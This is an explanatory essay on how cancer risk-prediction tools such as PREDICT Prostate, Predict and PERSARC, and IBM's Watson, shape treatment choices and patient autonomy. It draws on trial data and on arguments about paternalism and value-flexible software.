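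A prediction's time horizon can affect the patient's choice because harms and benefits arrive at different times. The side effects of prostate surgery begin at once, while any gain in survival takes years to appear. A five-year forecast would make surgery look almost pointless, whereas the 15-year forecast in PREDICT Prostate is long enough to show a benefit. The longer forecast may be the most relevant to a man of 55, but a man of 75 with heart disease may care most about the next five years.

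Developers also decide which harms to leave out. The Utrecht anaesthetists had no figures for the side effects of anti-nausea drugs. Similarly, the Predict website showed how many more women would survive with chemotherapy, but not how many would suffer side effects. Some cancer treatments also raise the risk of dying from other causes, which for some patients outweighs the benefit. When Farmer and colleagues published their redesign, Predict did not yet include that risk either.

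Someone chooses the cut-off at which a risk becomes a recommendation. A directive tool has a cut-off built in, but doctors can also apply their own to an assistive tool's prediction before the patient arrives. Farmer and colleagues watched a team of breast cancer clinicians in Cambridge spend about three minutes on each patient. The team used Predict to judge whether a treatment added enough survival to be worth recommending, and found it most useful when the gain was small, around 3% to 5%. If a team decides that a gain of 2% is too small to recommend chemotherapy, a woman who would have accepted it might never hear that it was an option.

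### Why two patients with the same risk can choose differently

Suppose a retired teacher and a professional violinist have the same breast cancer and the same predicted risk of recurrence, 20% over ten years. Chemotherapy would lower that risk to 15%, but it would make each woman feel ill for several months and give her a 10% chance of lasting numbness in her fingers.

If a recurrence counts as 100 units of harm, a five-point fall in its risk is worth 5 units. Both women rate the months of illness at 2 units. The teacher thinks numb fingers would be a tenth as bad as a recurrence, or 10 units. The violinist rates them at 60 because they would end her career.

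| | Teacher | Violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of recurrence | +5 | +5 |
| Months of illness | −2 | −2 |
| 10% chance of numb fingers | −1 | −6 |
| Balance | +2 | −3 |

The teacher should have chemotherapy and the violinist should not, even though an accurate tool predicts the same risk of recurrence for both. That risk is above the teacher's treatment threshold of 12% but below the violinist's threshold of 32%.

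A hospital that treated everyone above 15% would give both women chemotherapy. Its doctors would all make the same decision, but the violinist would be worse off than with no treatment.

The opposite mistake is to attribute every difference in decisions to patients' values. If the violinist had declined because she believed that chemotherapy never works, or because her oncologist disliked prescribing it, her values would not explain the decision. Newly diagnosed patients also can't state their preferences nearly as precisely as the numbers in the table do. Most people have never had to weigh numb fingers against a recurrence, and they may form a view only while discussing it.

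### The charge that software brings back paternalism

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that systems like Watson could undo decades of progress towards shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. She starts from the point that the two women illustrate, that the best treatment depends partly on what the patient values. Watson sorted treatments into green, amber and red groups by a single standard that the patient had no part in choosing. Nothing prompted the doctor or the patient to notice that the ranking rested on a value judgement. They could easily take it for the medically correct answer, and the computer would then decide for the patient as doctors once did.

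McDougall argues that if the patient's values matter, they should shape the ranking from the beginning. The patient can still say what she wants once the list is on the screen, but McDougall considers this too late, because a patient who can only react to a finished list has a smaller role. The violinist would have to argue against a treatment marked in green, which the teacher could simply accept.

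McDougall proposes what she calls value-flexible software. Designers already use a method called value-sensitive design to build human values into technology, but mostly for values that a whole community shares. She argues that medical software must be able to change its ranking of treatments for each patient. If the violinist told the system how much her fingers mattered, chemotherapy would move down her list but not the teacher's. Used this way, the software could improve on many present consultations, in which nobody asks patients what matters to them.

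It is hard to give a system an accurate account of a patient's values. GPs who said how many needless referrals they would accept per cancer found did not act in line with their own numbers, and there is no reason to expect patients to do better in the week of a diagnosis. McDougall recognises that a patient's priorities may also change as the illness progresses. A system that asked only once could therefore rank treatments by a preference the patient no longer had.

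### What can be said in reply

Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish between handing a machine the decision and asking it for advice. Watson gave advice, so in theory the doctor and patient kept their authority. But they don't think the distinction settles the matter, because Watson proposed answers, and users could give those answers anything from very little weight to complete control. How much authority the patient keeps therefore depends on how much weight the answers are given in the consultation.

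A stronger reply is that doctors impose values too. The GPs differed widely in how many patients they would refer to find one cancer, and few patients could know their own GP's threshold. Patients also depend on their doctor's beliefs about the facts. If PREDICT Prostate is right, the specialists who worked without it overestimated the survival benefit of radical treatment more than fivefold. A man who hears such an estimate from his surgeon is not making a free choice, even if the surgeon asks for his opinion. A shared estimate gives him something to check the advice against.

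Whether software frees patients from one doctor's habits depends on which doctors trained it. Oncologists at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, trained Watson. Researchers found that its advice matched that of doctors in Thailand in 83% of cases, and some mismatches arose because the Thai doctors preferred guidelines from outside the United States. Studies in South Korea found agreement of only around 40%. Di Nucci and colleagues warn of "medical colonialism", in which poorer health systems come under pressure to defer to expertise that doesn't account for local diets and circumstances.

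A tool can also affect many more patients than one doctor does. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, but this won't help if both use the same software. But developers can publish a tool's cut-off and quickly change it for everyone, which nobody can do with the private thresholds of several thousand doctors. McDougall's charge seems fair against a tool that ranks treatments by one fixed goal, and much weaker against one that shows what is likely to happen under each option and leaves the ranking to the patient.

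### More options discussed, but the same treatment

PERSARC, a tool of the second kind, estimates survival for people with a soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, in an arm or leg. They usually have surgery, with or without radiotherapy. Removing a wide margin of tissue around the tumour can damage the limb. Radiotherapy may let the surgeon remove less, but it can cause infections, stiffness and slower healing. Experts have not agreed on the best approach, so the patient's priorities should strongly influence the choice.

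In *Evaluating the effectiveness of a risk prediction model (PERSARC)*, Kruiswijk, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned seven Dutch hospitals, with 120 patients in total, to use the tool or continue as usual. Clinicians with PERSARC used it in the meetings where specialists agree on a recommendation and when talking to the patient. A week after the decision, patients answered questions about what they knew and about their decisional conflict, a score from 0 to 100 for how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported they felt about the choice.

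| | Usual care | With PERSARC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician reported discussing at least two options | 35% | 93% |
| Clinician reported discussing complete removal without radiotherapy | 22% | 93% |
| Patient had adequate knowledge | 82% | 86% |
| Average decisional conflict | 23.1 | 18.9 |
| Treatment chosen: radiotherapy, then complete removal | 89% | 88% |
| Treatment chosen: complete removal without radiotherapy | 9% | 9% |

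The differences in knowledge, conflict and treatment could all easily be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool reported mentioning the option of surgery alone to nearly every patient, but patients did not choose it more often.

The increase in options discussed is less certain than the figures of 93% and 35% suggest. Clinicians reported it on a checklist, knowing which group they were in, and 35 of the 120 checklists are missing. Nearly half of the completed checklists in the usual-care group came from one hospital, and almost all of those in the PERSARC group came from two. The gap may therefore partly reflect how doctors at those hospitals normally talk to patients. When Kruiswijk and colleagues allowed for differences between hospitals, the odds ratio was 63.9, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3,507.5, so there is probably an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

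The knowledge test was too easy to detect much. Patients passed if they judged at least three of six statements correctly. If the only possible answers were true and false, 66% of people would pass by guessing.

One explanation for the unchanged treatments is that patients heard about the option of surgery alone and sensibly preferred to have radiotherapy as well. Another is that clinicians steered the decision. In a companion study, the team found that clinicians mostly used PERSARC to support the plan they already favoured. Kruiswijk and colleagues call this "implicit steering" and report that it left patients feeling they had no genuine choice. A survival estimate can steer patients effectively because they will find a percentage harder to dispute than an opinion. A checklist may not reveal this steering, since a surgeon can tick both options after describing one in a sentence and the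 other for ten minutes.

### Men who saw their own prostate cancer estimates

Researchers have tested PREDICT Prostate in a trial with patients as well as one with clinicians. Madaan, Thurtle and colleagues, in *Clinical impact of the Predict Prostate risk communication tool*, randomised 145 men at eight British centres between 2018 and 2020. All were choosing between radical treatment and active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses. One group received the usual information, and the other also received a structured presentation of the tool's estimates.

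Average decisional conflict was 16.1 among men who saw the estimates and 21.7 among those who did not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Men who saw the estimates also thought they were less likely to die from prostate cancer and expected to gain less from radical treatment, and Madaan and colleagues judged these expectations more accurate. Of these men, 57% said the predicted risk of dying from the cancer was lower than they had expected, and 36% said the estimates made them less likely to choose radical treatment.

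Yet the treatments the men chose did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial was small, so this is only weak evidence that the predictions had no effect on choice. If about half of the men in each group chose radical treatment, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points. It is also unclear how much of the fall in conflict came from the numbers, since the usual-care group had no extra presentation.

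The reductions in conflict were similar in the two trials, 5.6 points in the prostate trial and 4.2 in the sarcoma trial. Only the prostate trial showed that a tool reduced conflict, because the confidence interval in the sarcoma trial ran from a fall of 9.3 points to a rise of 0.9. The sarcoma patients may still have benefited just as much.

Lower conflict is an ambiguous goal. A patient whose surgeon presents one treatment as the only sensible course may feel no conflict. Kruiswijk and colleagues note that thinking carefully about the alternatives can make a patient more conflicted, even though the decision is better informed.

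### Measuring whether treatment fits the patient

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose value-congruence as a more direct test. The term comes from research on decision aids for patients and means the extent to which patients get the treatment that fits what they care about. They also draw on the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which concerns how people make up their minds, and practical autonomy, which concerns whether they can act on their decisions. They argue that the way Watson presented its results could affect decisional autonomy, and that the way it produced its knowledge could affect practical autonomy.

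Patients' choices can match their values better even when the overall treatment rate stays the same. In a group of 100 patients, for example, 50 might mainly want to avoid a recurrence and 50 to avoid side effects.

| | Treated, of 50 who fear recurrence most | Treated, of 50 who fear side effects most | Total treated | Patients whose treatment fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
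| With the tool | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90 |

If a tool changes patients' choices in opposite directions, the changes can cancel out, and a trial that compares only the totals would show no effect. This could have happened in the prostate trial. There was less room for it among the sarcoma patients, since almost nine in ten had the same treatment in both groups.

Researchers who use this measure have to ask patients about their values before the decision, because people tend to adjust their priorities to fit a choice they have already made. They must also check that patients understood the options. Otherwise, a patient who badly wants to avoid a recurrence but picks a treatment that does nothing to prevent one could be counted as having chosen in line with her values.

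### Patients who chose against their oncologist's advice

If patients have a real choice, we should expect some to reject the recommendation. *The impact of the 21-gene assay on adjuvant treatment decisions* (Kuchel, Robinson and colleagues, 2016) recorded the clinician's and the patient's sides of the decision for 137 British patients with early breast cancer, before and after the assay result.

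| | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist recommended chemotherapy | 51% | 28% |
| Patient chose chemotherapy | 40% | 28% |

Before the test, patients were less keen on chemotherapy than their oncologists were. Afterwards, as many patients wanted chemotherapy as were advised to have it, but 14 patients (10.2%) still disagreed with their own oncologist. Seven declined chemotherapy that the oncologist recommended, and seven wanted it against advice.

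Nine of the 14 disagreements were among the 58 patients with an intermediate score, for whom the score was least decisive. The rate in this group was 16%, compared with 6% for everyone else. The seven patients who insisted on chemotherapy had a median age of 51, and cancer had reached the lymph nodes in four of them. Those who declined it had a median age of 64, and none had affected nodes. This roughly fits the idea that patients were weighing their own situations, but Kuchel and colleagues do not report anyone's reasons, and some of the 14 patients may have misunderstood the score.

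The 10% figure probably understates how often patients and oncologists disagree. Patients with a firm preference for or against chemotherapy never entered the study, and the researchers excluded six more who made up their minds without considering the score. In the Hungarian study, a quarter of the patients whose doctors recommended chemotherapy refused it.

Kuchel and colleagues also analysed separately the patients who met the official British criteria for the test. In that group, the score changed 49% of oncologists' recommendations but only 29% of patients' choices, which the researchers took as a sign that patients needed more education about the benefits of chemotherapy. Some may have needed it, but only 42% of these patients had wanted chemotherapy before the test, while oncologists had recommended it to 60%, so a low score could reverse fewer choices than recommendations. Attributing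 every difference between patients' choices and doctors' recommendations to patients' ignorance is a mild form of the paternalism that worries McDougall.

Decisional conflict fell from 22.1 to 12.7 after the test. There was no comparison group, so the effect of the score cannot be separated from the effects of a second consultation and a few more weeks to think.

### What user testing changed in Predict

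When Farmer and colleagues began work on Predict, its builders had tested its statistics thoroughly but had not tested whether people could understand its display. They had designed the site mainly for clinicians. It showed survival as a stacked bar, with a segment for the extra survival from each treatment.

The team asked 50 members of the public to read results from it. 92% gave the right survival figure for women who had no further treatment after surgery, but only 58% did so for women on hormone therapy and 46% for women on hormone therapy with chemotherapy. Many reported the extra survival from the treatment instead of the total. Some may have misread the question rather than the chart, but a patient who made the same mistake with her own results could think her chance of survival was 5% when it was 85%.

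The redesigned site offers five ways to see the same result, including a table, a survival curve and a grid of icons. Users can choose the time horizon, which the old site had fixed at five and ten years. Other studies of risk communication had recommended icons shaped like people, but women in a focus group found them too upsetting, so the new site uses abstract shapes.

The site now also shows the percentage of women who would survive if none died of breast cancer. If a patient's predicted survival is 60% and this figure is 70%, treating the cancer could add at most ten percentage points, so a treatment that adds five achieves half of the possible benefit. Without the second figure, a patient may assume that cancer would cause all of the deaths in the other 40%.

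Some changes involved value judgements. Users disagreed about whether to show the uncertainty in each estimate, so the team included a range but switched it off by default to avoid overwhelming people. Most users will probably never switch it on. A patient whose choice depends on a 3% gain might want to know that the true figure could be 1% or 5%.

The largest gap, which testing could not fix, was the lack of data on side effects. Patients and members of the public wanted to know how likely and how severe the side effects were, and some would have refused a treatment with a small benefit if the side effects were bad enough. Patients already on treatment sometimes ask what they would lose by stopping. The team had begun collecting data on side effects but could not yet put it on the site. Until those figures are available, a patient like the violinist gets a precise number for the benefit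 of treatment but has to guess at the side effects.

### What to tell patients about a tool

According to Di Nucci and colleagues, a doctor who justifies a treatment by saying "It's what Watson recommends" has not obtained informed consent. They don't think "It's what I recommend" is good enough either, but at least the patient can question the doctor. A doctor who cites Watson is deferring to an authority that the patient cannot see or question.

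The violinist's oncologist could explain the advice better without being technical. He could tell her that a tool has estimated her risk from the records of earlier patients, and that of 100 women like her, about 20 would have a recurrence within ten years without chemotherapy and 15 with it. He could add that the estimate doesn't account for numb fingers, and that the hospital recommends chemotherapy above a risk of 15%, a cut-off it chose itself. She could then distinguish the forecast from the hospital's opinion about how much benefit is enough.

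The questions people asked about Predict suggest what else they want to know. They asked why the site ignored seemingly relevant factors such as exercise or the type of surgery. They reasonably suspected that long-term forecasts must rest on old data and so miss recent improvements in treatment. They also wondered why different tools gave different answers, and what a percentage could mean for one person whose cancer will either return or not. Women in the focus group thought technical information about the model was important but could not understand it, so a doctor who hands patients a model's documentation has told them very little.

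Some patients don't want to know their predicted survival. One asked on a forum why anybody would, when living through the illness was bad enough. In *Risk-Prediction Models for Clinical Decision-Making in Sarcoma Care*, a 2025 survey of 278 sarcoma clinicians, 65% said they used prediction models in consultations, partly to give a prognosis when a patient asked for one, but some feared causing needless anxiety. The trials are somewhat reassuring, since PREDICT Prostate did not significantly change men's anxiety and PERSARC did not significantly change patients' worry about cancer. But everyone in those trials had agreed to take part, and people who dread a forecast may well have declined. A doctor can ask how much a patient wants to know before showing her the prediction.

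A patient who would rather not hear her survival figure may still want to know that a tool influenced the advice. This matters most when doctors make decisions without her. *ASO Author Reflections*, a commentary by the survey's authors, reports that 27% of the clinicians used the models often or always in specialists' meetings, compared with 20% in consultations. The clinicians also estimated that about half of sarcoma patients have more than one viable treatment. If the meeting has already ruled one out because of a prediction, the surgeon should tell the patient which treatment it was and why, because she is unlikely to ask about an option she has never heard of.
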